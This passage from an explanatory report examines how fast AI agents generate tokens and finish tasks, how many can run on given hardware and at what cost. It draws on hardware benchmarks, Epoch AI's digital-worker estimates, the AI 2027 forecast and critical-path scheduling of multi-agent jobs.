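Batching spreads this reading over many users, because once the chip has read a parameter, it can use it for every request in the batch. By this simple formula, an H100 could serve about 300 requests at once before the arithmetic took longer than the reading, so batches up to that size would not slow anyone's output. Agents reach a limit earlier because their inputs are long. The chip must also read the stored results for each request's earlier text, which, unlike the parameters, are different for every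 request. Larger batches also require sending more data between chips. A company that wants high output speed therefore keeps its batches small and serves fewer agents per chip.

Spreading the model over several chips shortens the reading, since each chip reads only its own part. But the chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer, and this takes longer as the number of chips grows. With n chips and L layers, Erdil's simplified formula for a large model is:

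time per token = 8 × L × h × (√n − 1) + p × N / (n × B)

Adding chips eventually makes a model slower, because the extra communication takes more time than the faster reading saves. The delay h for one message between neighbouring chips is about a millionth of a second, and the chips must exchange messages in each of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers. With 26 H100s, reading the weights from memory takes 1.6 milliseconds per token and communication takes 2.6, which allows about 234 tokens per second. With 100 H100s, reading drops to 0.4 milliseconds but communication rises to 5.8, so the speed falls to about 160 tokens per second.

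Erdil finds that output speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. According to Epoch AI's summary of the result, speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. These rules are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of them for each token, which reduces both the data read from memory and the arithmetic.

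Companies can partly get around the one-at-a-time rule with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token, and the small model continues from there. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything itself. If the large model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, Erdil estimates that the method doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token.

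Companies have since improved on the hardware behind Erdil's figures, and chip designers expect much higher speeds. At the same conference as Dean, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, agreed that most of the delay at high speeds comes from communication. Computer Weekly reports that Nvidia is experimenting with simpler links between chips and that Dally thinks fairly large models could run at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. At 10,000, the agent in the worked example would still take about 5 minutes, unless its tools also got faster and the wait for the first token got shorter.

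### Current speeds and fast modes

Leading models in 2026 write far more slowly than that. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the output speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as 52.8 tokens per second. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 for the August version of V4 Pro, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Given these speeds and the median of 61.3 for Codex in the developers' logs, 60 is a reasonable value for the worked example.

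Published speeds are not always comparable, because some include the wait for the first token and others don't. Artificial Analysis uses both definitions. Its hardware test measures speed only after the first token arrives, while its *Comparison of Models* divides the output tokens by the total request time. For a turn with a 3.1-second wait and 214 tokens at 61.3 per second, the first method gives 61.3 tokens per second and the second about 32. The lower figure already includes the wait, so using it in the run-time formula without removing w would count the wait twice.

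Since early 2026, customers have also been able to pay for higher speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page lists output speeds up to 2.5 times the normal rate for Claude Opus 5.5, using the same model but running it differently. The gain is mainly in output speed rather than in the wait for the first token, and fast mode doesn't speed up slow tools. In the worked example, multiplying output speed by 2.5 would cut the run from 16 minutes to 9.4, making it 1.7 times as fast.

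The price premium for fast mode has fallen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, the first version, for Claude Opus 4.6, cost up to six times the standard rate, with a million output tokens priced at $150 instead of $25. For Claude Fable 5.2, the premium is double the standard rate. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code lists $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, compared with the standard $8 and $40 in its *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement. Fast mode on the less capable Opus 5.5 also costs $8 and $40, so a customer can pay the same price per token for a faster model or a more capable one.

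Whether fast mode is worth the premium depends on whether someone is waiting for the agent. When fast mode came out, Anthropic recommended it for live debugging and other urgent work, and standard mode for long unsupervised runs. The almost 7 minutes saved in the worked example help a programmer who is watching the agent, but not one who leaves it running overnight.

### Fewer tokens and fewer turns

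An agent can also finish sooner by writing less. Halving the number of tokens per turn saves as much time as doubling the output speed. Halving the number of turns saves more, because it also removes half the waits and tool calls. In the worked example, doubling the output speed reduces the run to 10.6 minutes, and taking 50 turns instead of 100 reduces it to 8 minutes.

This is how agents in the freelancer study could be fast overall even though their individual actions were slow. They averaged about 34 actions, which would take five and a half minutes at the worked example's 9.7 seconds per turn.

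Agents that operate a computer through its screen can't save as many steps, since they have to click and type as a person would. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) describes an agent that took more than 40 minutes to complete one such task. Another finished the same task in 54 steps but took almost twice as long. Calls to the model for planning and checking progress took 76 to 96% of the first agent's time across applications. The clicks were quick, but before each one the model had to process thousands of tokens and decide what to do.

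Newer models have reduced these times, though the tests have also become harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that in simulations for OSWorld 2.0, a later test of computer use, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Astra also scored higher, 72.6% against 65.7%. It may be faster partly because it uses fewer tokens. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in its coding index.

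Comparing models by output speed alone can therefore be misleading. A model that writes 80 tokens per second but needs 100,000 tokens for a task spends 21 minutes writing, while one that writes 50 per second but needs only 30,000 spends 10. Artificial Analysis publishes a "time per task", which is the number of output tokens divided by the output speed. The lowest in its comparison was 0.6 minutes, for GPT-6 Luna at a low reasoning setting. Time per task leaves out the time that tools take, so it is a lower limit on run time.

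### Comparing tokens with human thought

People sometimes skip run times and compare a model's output speed with the speed of human thought. The usual figure for human thought comes from an Epoch AI essay on how many "digital workers" the hardware of AI companies could support. Epoch assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. That is about 8 tokens per second, so a model that writes 60 tokens per second seems about 7 times as fast.

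The result depends heavily on which human activity the model is compared with. A fast typist writes about one word per second, so a model that produces 60 tokens per second, or about 45 words, is about 45 times faster. Reading speed used to be the standard, because people read a chatbot's answers as they appeared. Epoch AI notes that this standard became obsolete when models began to work in loops, where people don't read most of the text.

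The comparison with thought also assumes that a person and a model need the same number of tokens for the same task. Epoch gives a reason to doubt this. On METR's software tasks, it reports, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At 8.4 tokens per second, a person thinks only about 30,000 tokens in an hour. The model therefore needs about 3 to 33 times as many, which can cancel out its advantage in speed:

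speed ratio = (model's tokens per second / person's tokens per second) / (model's tokens / person's tokens)

At 60 tokens per second, an agent takes 28 minutes to write 100,000 tokens and 4.6 hours to write 1 million. Not counting tool time, it would be about twice as fast as the person in the first case and four to five times slower in the second.

These times are right only if Epoch counted output tokens. Epoch doesn't say so directly, but it prices the tokens at $10 per million, the rate for GPT-5's output. The distinction matters because agents read far more than they write. In the developers' logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the models processed about 290 input tokens for each output token, because nearly all the earlier text counts as input again on every turn. If Epoch's million tokens included input in that proportion, only about 3,400 would be output, and the model would write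 them in less than a minute.

The upper end of the range is also hard to reconcile with METR's statement that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. Either few successful runs are that long, the model ran faster, or the count includes some input.

Epoch used these numbers to estimate how much work the hardware could do in total, and acknowledges that it glossed over how fast the models run. It also warns against treating one human token as equal to one GPT-5 token, because the ratio varies by task. For translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The figure of 8 tokens per second is too uncertain for estimating how fast an agent works, and timing the agent on the actual task makes it unnecessary.

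### Does chip speed say anything about thinking speed?

Some people argue that AI must think millions of times faster than humans because its hardware is faster. Connections between brain cells typically fire 1 to 100 times per second, while a modern AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, which is at least 10 million times as often.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post written when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip, argues that clock speed is a misleading measure of an AI's speed because a chip does almost nothing useful in one clock tick. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, fetching a number from the nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a language model, takes about 4.5 millionths of a second, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication that uses the chip efficiently takes about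 100 millionths of a second. A large model needs about 200 of these in sequence for each token, so each token takes about 20 milliseconds, a rate of 50 tokens per second.

Erdil's later work allows over 200 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters, so the figure of 50 was not a lasting limit. But his results support the main argument that a chip's clock speed can't measure how fast a model thinks. On H100s with the same clock speed, his simplified formula gives a maximum of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 56 for GPT-4.

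People take longer than agents on many tasks, as the timed comparisons show. The post nevertheless claims that current models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, because the brain does an estimated 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough to run a large language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But this is a comparison of total computing capacity, and a brain can't use its capacity to write 1,000 tokens per second.

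In the comments on the post, an AI chip engineer replied that the limits come from how companies build hardware today. Current chips reuse the same circuits for different parts of a model. The engineer estimated that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in the model could run 1 to 2 million times faster than the brain. For a model with 175 billion parameters, such a machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

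Another participant objected that signals can't travel faster than light. A single chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about 2 square kilometres, and a signal could cross it at most about 300,000 times per second. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links, so each chip could keep its fast clock. But messages between the chips would still take time, and each layer of the model has to wait for the one before it. The same communication delay limits output speed in Erdil's calculations.

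The engineer also conceded that nobody is likely to build such a machine soon, because the same amount of silicon is worth more in slower hardware that many users share. The argument implies that much faster models may be physically possible, but it includes no estimate of any existing agent's speed.

AI can be slower than people even at tasks it is able to do. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed far more time than the best human players to match them. This contradicts the claim, which others in the discussion argued from experience, that AI does any task it can do far faster than people. The size of AI's speed advantage also varies enormously between tasks. Computers multiply numbers more than ten billion times faster than people, but one participant estimated that a language model producing 50 tokens per second writes only about 20 times faster than a quick typist.

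However fast its model runs, an agent still has to wait for its tools. In the worked example, tool calls take 100 seconds of the 16-minute run, so a faster model could make the run at most about ten times as fast.

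## How many agents can run at once, and at what cost

A company can get more work done by running more agents instead of faster ones, as far as its chips and budget allow. On a fixed set of chips, though, running more agents usually slows each one down.

### A few fast agents or many slow ones

The trade-off comes from handling many requests in one batch. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the consequences for a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With B requests at once, the time for a batch in milliseconds is about:

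batch time = max(869 + 0.5 × B, 1.5 × B)

The first quantity is the time to move data. Reading the parameters a thousand times, once per output token, takes 869 milliseconds however many requests share the batch, and each request adds half a millisecond for its own stored text. The second quantity is the time for the arithmetic, which grows with every request. The formula gives these speeds:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
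|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 767 | 667,000 |
| 1,738 | 384 | 667,000 |
| 8,690 | 77 | 667,000 |

As the number of simultaneous requests on the rack rises from one to 869, total output rises 580-fold and each user's speed falls by a third. Beyond that point the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used, so doubling the number of requests halves each user's speed and leaves total output unchanged.

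Real racks are slower than their rated specifications suggest. Epoch compared its formulas with 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections and speculative decoding, Epoch estimates that the rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second. That is enough to serve about 11,000 requests at once at 35 tokens per second each, the lowest speed that Epoch assumes users will accept.

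Agents are harder to serve than this because their inputs are longer. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, adding more requests stops helping at 130 instead of 869. Memory can also run out. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a hardware test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, replayed 393 recorded Claude Code sessions. One server with eight Nvidia B300 chips could hold about 43 million tokens of earlier text in its fast memory. Divided among 384 sessions, that is 112,000 tokens each, close to the median of 119,000 in the developers' logs. If every session held twice as much text, about half as many would fit.

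A server can keep the overflow in slower memory, but fetching it takes time, which users notice mainly as a longer wait for the first token. Quilici and colleagues say that nine in ten requests to a typical production system start producing output within 0.2 to 5 seconds. They consider waits beyond 5 to 10 seconds acceptable only for background work, such as very long unsupervised runs. The same chips can therefore support more agents when programmers aren't waiting for the output, such as overnight.

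### Agents per megawatt

AA-AgentPerf, a hardware test by Artificial Analysis, originally expressed this trade-off as a number of agents. According to *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), each simulated agent replays a recorded session of a real agent working on a problem in a public code repository. Sessions have up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 input tokens. The chips run the model, and a short pause replaces each tool call.

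The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a performance target, then searches for the largest number that meets every target. Three quarters of requests must reach a set output speed, and 95% must receive their first token within a set time. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Artificial Analysis used three tiers at launch: 20 tokens per second with a wait of at most 10 seconds, 60 tokens per second with at most 5 seconds, and 180 tokens per second with at most 3 seconds. It then divided the number of agents by the power the chips drew, because electricity increasingly limits how many chips a company can run.

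The best-known results come from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in the test. The table also includes two launch figures from a secondary source, *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026).

| Hardware | Tokens per second per agent | Agents per megawatt | Agents per chip | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 20 | 91,507 | – | Callahan |
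| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 30 | 61,400 | 57.5 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia H200 | 30 | 2,600 | 1.4 | Nvidia |
| AMD MI355X | 20 | 3,551 | – | Callahan |

Nvidia's figures don't exactly match the published test. Its technical post lists tiers of 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second, none of which appears in the Artificial Analysis announcement. Another Nvidia post about the same results gives speeds of 20 and 60. In both posts, Nvidia advertises an advantage of "up to 20x" over the H200, while the figures in the table give nearly 24x.

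The GB300 figure is still plausible. Multiplying the number of agents per megawatt by the speed of each gives 1.83 million tokens per second per megawatt at Callahan's 20 tokens per second and 1.84 million at Nvidia's 30. The totals would be this close if the chips had reached their maximum output and were only dividing it among different numbers of agents. Nvidia's two GB300 figures also imply that each chip drew about 940 watts, which is reasonable for a chip of this class.

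Epoch separately calculates that, for requests with 25,000 tokens of input, all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 (about 3.4 million) could generate 6 billion tokens per second. That is about 1,760 per chip, close to the 1,725 (57.5 × 30) from Nvidia's figures. The match is partly luck, since the models differ and agents in AA-AgentPerf pause for tool calls, but it makes a severalfold error unlikely.

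The gap between the GB300 and the H200 is harder to interpret. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and the AMD chip and warned that both might have more room for improvement. Part of the gap is real and comes from memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. That would fill about 70% of the memory in a server with eight H200s but only 4% of the memory in a GB300 rack, which leaves the rack far more room for agents' stored text. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was competitive on cost with a few users but fell behind with many because it ran out of memory.

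The size of the advantage also depends on the model and the speed. On AgentX's sessions, Nvidia reports that the GB300 produced up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as many with the larger Kimi K3. Nvidia puts its next system, Vera Rubin, at up to 30 times the GB300's output at 160 tokens per second. These figures are maximums. An older system can serve very few users at a speed it can barely reach, so almost any newer system will look many times better at that speed.

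Artificial Analysis has since dropped the tiers. It now runs each system at fixed numbers of agents and plots total throughput against output speed. The main chart on its *AA-AgentPerf* page now shows throughput per megawatt for a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Total throughput includes input tokens, even cached ones, so dividing it by output speed doesn't give the number of agents.

### From the test to a data centre

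AA-AgentPerf reports more agents per megawatt than a data centre could run on a megawatt from the grid, because the test counts only the power of the AI chips and their memory, leaving out ordinary processors, networking and cooling. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, puts the peak power of a data centre at about 1,700 watts for each B200, the generation before the B300. At that rate, Nvidia's 57.5 agents per chip would come to about 34,000 per megawatt of data-centre power, instead of 61,400.

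The simulated tools could make the count too low or too high. In the developers' logs, tools took roughly 17 of the 29 seconds in an average turn. An agent doesn't use the AI chips while it waits for a tool, so the chips could serve about twice as many agents that work like this, provided there is memory for their stored text. But the tools need processors too, and AA-AgentPerf doesn't test whether a company has enough of them to run, for example, a thousand agents' compilations at once.

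The test also covers only models with downloadable weights, since Artificial Analysis has to run them on each system. Closed models such as Claude and GPT may be larger or smaller, and their makers may serve them differently, so a count for DeepSeek V4 Pro is only a rough guide to how many Claude agents the same chips could support.

### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

Counting agents doesn't measure how much human work they could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that amount for OpenAI by dividing the tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day by the tokens that correspond to one person's working day.

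Epoch calculated the daily tokens in two ways, one of which starts from the hardware. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s and used roughly 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Epoch assumed that the chips achieved 5 to 30% of their maximum arithmetic speed, which gives about 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that comes to very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

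The other calculation starts from usage. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for customers who reach the models through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two calculations into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch then compared this result with the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google reported. Google's totals very likely include input tokens, according to Epoch's later article on the compute crunch, which weakens the comparison. If eight in nine of those tokens were input, Google's models would have generated about 4 trillion a day.

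The number of workers depends on the divisor:

| Basis for one person's day | Tokens per day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | About 80 million |
| GPT-5's tokens for a day of human work, low | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5's tokens for a day of human work, high | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Dividing by 240,000 treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. The task-based divisor, which covers eight hours of METR's software tasks, is larger because GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person for the same work.

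The task-based divisor is better for estimating how much work agents could take over, since it is based on finished work. But it comes only from software tasks, so Epoch combined both approaches. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

A digital worker in this sense is an amount of work, so 7 million digital workers don't correspond to 7 million running agents. Spread over 24 hours, 19 trillion tokens come to 220 million per second, which is the output of about 3.7 million agents writing 60 tokens per second nonstop. If those agents did the work of 7 million people, each would complete about two human workdays every 24 hours.

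Epoch also tried a method from earlier forecasts, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's hardware would amount to only about 100,000 workers. Epoch says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. The brain's computing power isn't known well enough for this method to show how many workers the hardware could match.

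The estimate applies only to tasks that the model can do. If GPT-5 could debug code but couldn't do the rest of a software engineer's job, an employer couldn't replace the engineer with a digital worker. Seven million digital workers would be a small fraction of the world's workers, but more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch puts at about 10,000.

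### A year of growth

The world's capacity to run agents has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6 times. Agent capacity grew faster because newer chips have improved especially in what long sessions need. The article on the compute crunch estimates that total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1 times a year and arithmetic speed 3.4 times.

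Multiplying the median of 7 million by the factor of 4.6 gives about 32 million digital workers in late 2026. This assumes that OpenAI's capacity grew as fast as the world's, and it may have grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power increased about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If that rate continued, and agent capacity again grew 1.8 times as much as computing power, the result would be about 50 million.

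Both updates also assume that model size and the number of tokens per task haven't changed. A larger model or one that reasons for longer would do less work on the same chips, and a more efficient one would do more. The top of the original interval is 750 times the bottom, so a year of growth changes the estimate by much less than its uncertainty.

Demand for tokens may be growing faster than supply. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens that chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold. A shortage is most likely for agents with long inputs. Epoch estimates that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input. At 35 tokens per second each, 500 million is enough for about 14 million agents.

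That figure may be too low for coding agents, because Epoch's calculation assumes that the chips process each request's whole input, whereas the cache covered 95.7% of input tokens in the developers' logs. But if demand keeps outgrowing supply, who can run agents will depend on price, and Epoch expects access to the best models to become more expensive.

### What a finished task costs

The cost of an agent's work compared with a person's depends on three numbers:

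cost ratio = a / (w × r)

Here a is what an agent costs per hour of run time, w is what a person costs per hour, and r is the speed ratio. The speed ratio matters because an agent that works four times as fast as a person needs a quarter of the hours.

The developers' logs allow a rough estimate of a. At 29 seconds and 520 output tokens per turn, an agent writes about 65,000 tokens per hour, which cost $2.60 at Claude Fable 5.2's standard prices. With 290 input tokens for each output token, the agent also reads about 19 million tokens per hour. The 4.3% of input tokens that miss the cache cost about $6.40. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, they add $14, for a total of about $23 per hour.

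If an engineer costs $75 an hour and an agent works four times as fast, the cost ratio is about 8%. If the agent were no faster than the engineer, the ratio would be 31%. Most of the agent's cost comes from rereading earlier text, so the price of cached input matters more here than the price of output.

Epoch's comparison for GPT-5 gives a similar range. An hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and the tokens for the same task cost $1 to $10, so the model costs 1 to 20% as much as the person.

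A 2026 analysis of METR's public data compared the cost of AI and human work across many models and tasks. For each model, it used tasks that the model had completed and that took people between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's 50% time horizon. For the leading models, the median cost of the tokens was roughly 3% of the cost of the human work. This ratio hadn't risen as models moved from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours.

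The exact percentage is uncertain. METR's data give only the total tokens for most runs, so the analyst assumed that about half were input and half output. The resulting cost estimates agreed reasonably well with the actual costs METR had recorded for a few runs. Counting only successful runs also favours cheap ones. Including failures raised the ratio for some reasoning models, whose failed runs cost a lot, but barely changed it for most others.

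A tight budget didn't slow progress much either. The analyst calculated the length of the longest tasks that a model could complete at least half the time for no more than a fixed share of what a person would cost. With a limit of 1/32, or about 3%, this length doubled roughly every three months, almost as fast as with no limit.

The philosopher Toby Ord had drawn the opposite conclusion from METR's results, finding moderate evidence that the hourly cost of leading models was rising exponentially. He divided the budget at which a model's time horizon stops improving by the length of that horizon. The objection in the later analysis is that this budget has to cover the most expensive tasks, which are much longer than the horizon. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length. The objection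 is convincing for the typical cost of a successful task, but Ord's figure is closer to what a company must be willing to spend if it also wants the hardest successes.

It is less clear whether agents stay cheap on the longest tasks. In METR's data, the cost ratio falls as successful tasks get longer. But models complete few of the longest tasks, and those are probably the ones they can do cheaply. The result therefore doesn't show what an average task of that length would cost if a model could do it. Few of METR's original tasks took people more than eight hours, so the 3% figure is also weak evidence about the cost of projects that last for days.

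Costs can rise faster than the number of turns if an agent rereads all the earlier text on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, 100 turns require about 5 million input tokens and 200 turns about 20 million, so doubling the number of turns can cost up to four times as much. Agents can avoid this by replacing old text with a summary or by starting afresh on part of the job, but they risk losing information they need.

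Even at a low cost per task, running many agents all day is expensive. Epoch cites reports that Apple allows some software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. At $23 per hour, that pays for about 13 hours of agent run time, or one to two agents throughout an eight-hour day. A hundred agents would cost $18,400 for those eight hours. Budgets can therefore limit the number of agents long before the supply of chips does. Some users have expanded their use quickly despite the prices. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month.

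### AI 2027's copies and thinking speeds

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research during 2027. Its figures for the number and speed of AI researchers come from Dean's supplement, which projects 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. Dean equates the 2027 speed with roughly 20 times human thinking speed.

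In Dean's forecast for early 2027, the leading company has the equivalent of about 7 million H100s and uses 6% of this computing power to run AI researchers. That share consists of 4,000 specialised inference chips that Dean expects the company to develop. Each chip is as large as 60 H100s, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. The AI model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes.

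With one instance of the model on each chip and some memory reserved for other uses, 11 terabytes remain for stored text. Dean allows each copy 20,000 tokens of text, which take 25 gigabytes, so 440 copies fit. To generate one token for every copy, the chip has to read the parameters and all the stored text, 16 terabytes in total. At 720 terabytes per second, each copy gets 45 tokens per second.

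Spreading one instance over ten chips, with only ten copies sharing it, raises the speed to 1,350 tokens per second, but a thousand chips would then support 1,000 copies instead of 440,000. Dean's forecast lies between these extremes. Its figures for early 2027 fit four chips per instance, with 300 copies sharing each instance. Every token then requires reading 12.5 terabytes at 2,880 terabytes per second, which gives 230 tokens per second, and 4,000 chips support 300,000 copies.

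The hardware forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch estimated 1.1 million for OpenAI that autumn. Dean's 4,000 chips have about the same total memory bandwidth as 5,000 GB300 racks. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks by the end of 2025.

The number of copies looks achievable too, although Dean's assumption of 20,000 tokens of text per agent is out of date. In AgentX's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request contained 88,000 tokens. On Dean's figures, that would cut the number of copies that fit by a factor of more than four. But newer models store text far more compactly. By Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6, 88,000 tokens take about 3 gigabytes, an eighth of what Dean allows for 20,000. Dean's model is ten times as large, so its saving might be smaller.

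Current data give less support to the speed of 230 tokens per second. Leading models write about 50 to 80 tokens per second at standard settings, so 230 would be three to five times as fast. Dean's calculation assumes that communication between chips doesn't slow the model down, and Dean is fairly confident that including this delay wouldn't change the results much. Erdil's formula for output speed suggests otherwise for today's hardware. Matching the bandwidth of four of Dean's chips takes five GB300 racks, which hold 360 chips. With that many chips, 250 layers and the H100's message delay, communication alone would take 36 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to 28 tokens per second. Speculative decoding could double or triple that speed. Reaching 230 would require a smaller model or much faster links, which Dean's specialised chip might have.

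The later figures depend on further advances. Running 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second would require the best model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. Dean calls the assumptions about how companies will use their hardware a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

One commenter estimated the scenario's effect on jobs by multiplying its 50,000 agents by their thinking speed (15 times that of humans) and their assumed working hours (five times those of people), which gave about 4 million jobs. This estimate assumes that agents that think 15 times as fast as people also work 15 times as fast. If the agents needed 10 times as many tokens as a person for the same work, which is within the range that Epoch found for GPT-5, the result would be about 400,000 jobs.

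### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses similar numbers to describe what he calls powerful AI. He imagines a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

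The number of copies "matches projected cluster sizes by ~2027". According to a footnote explaining the speed, AI systems could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. For a 500-word page, the AI writes 25 words per second, about 25 times as fast as a quick typist. A person who reads 250 words per minute needs two minutes for the page, so the AI reads about 60 times as fast.

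In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the definition and asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses who take ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. The 50 million is an illustration, and he doesn't calculate it from any hardware. In the same passage, he writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans". Fortune (2026) reported the millions of copies as a prediction for about 2027.

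Running millions of copies of a model on current chips is realistic if the model costs no more to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro. At Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, 100,000 GB300s could serve 5.75 million agents at 30 tokens per second. Serving 50 million agents would take about 870,000 chips, more than half of all the GB300s sold by the end of 2025. Those chips would need about 1.5 gigawatts, at 1,700 watts each.

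How much faster an agent is than a person depends on the human activity used for comparison. Thirty tokens per second is about 22 times as fast as a quick typist but only 3.6 times as fast as Epoch's figure for human thought. Each copy would need 84 tokens per second to think ten times as fast as a person by that measure. If a chip's total output stayed the same, it could serve only about 20 copies at that speed, and 50 million copies would take 2.4 million chips. That is more than the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025, but fewer than the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s combined.

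The run times measured in the freelancer study and *Buildrix* give some support to the low end of Amodei's range. But neither study tested work at the level of a Nobel Prize winner or ran millions of agents at once. Amodei also warns that the response time of software and of the physical world may limit how fast the copies can work. For example, running more agents doesn't make the cells in a biology experiment grow faster.

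## When many agents finish one job sooner

Throughput grows with the number of agents when they work on separate tasks. Some steps in a single job need the results of others, so extra agents speed up the job only when several steps can run at the same time.

### Finding the critical path

The critical path sets the shortest possible time for a job. To find this longest chain of dependent steps, a planner lists all the steps, estimates how long an agent needs for each, and notes which steps each one has to wait for. Drawing an arrow from each step to the steps that need its result gives the job's dependency graph. The planner then works through the graph from the start:

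earliest finish = the step's own time + the latest finish among the steps it waits for

Suppose a library wants to put ten old archives on a searchable website, and the job would take one agent 40 hours.

| Step | Agent hours | Waits for | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the data format | 1 | – | Hour 1 |
| B. Build the database | 4 | A | Hour 5 |
| C. Build the search page | 3 | B | Hour 8 |
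| D. Convert ten archives | 3 each | A | Hour 4 |
| E. Test the whole site | 2 | C and D | Hour 10 |

The critical path is A, B, C and E, which takes 10 hours. Converting the archives is three quarters of the work, but it isn't on the critical path because ten agents could do it in 3 hours while another builds the database. The best schedules for different teams are:

| Agents | Hours | Times as fast as one agent |
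|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 |

With six agents, one builds the database and the search page while the other five convert two archives each. In a team of 100, the other 94 would have nothing useful to do. No team can finish 40 hours of work with a 10-hour critical path more than 4 times as fast as one agent.

A job with W hours of work and a critical path of L hours takes N agents at least W/N or L hours, whichever is longer. If no agent sits idle while a step is ready to start, they need at most L + (W − L)/N hours. For four agents in the library job, the lower limit is 10 hours and the upper limit is 17.5.

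Once it has six agents, the library can save more time only with faster agents or a different plan. If an agent could build the search page with sample data instead of waiting for the database, step C would depend only on A. The critical path would shrink to 7 hours, and 12 agents could finish 5.7 times sooner than one.

If a person would need 160 hours for the website, six agents are 16 times as fast as that person, but only 4 times as fast as six people who divide the job the same way.

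### Dividing, merging and resolving conflicts

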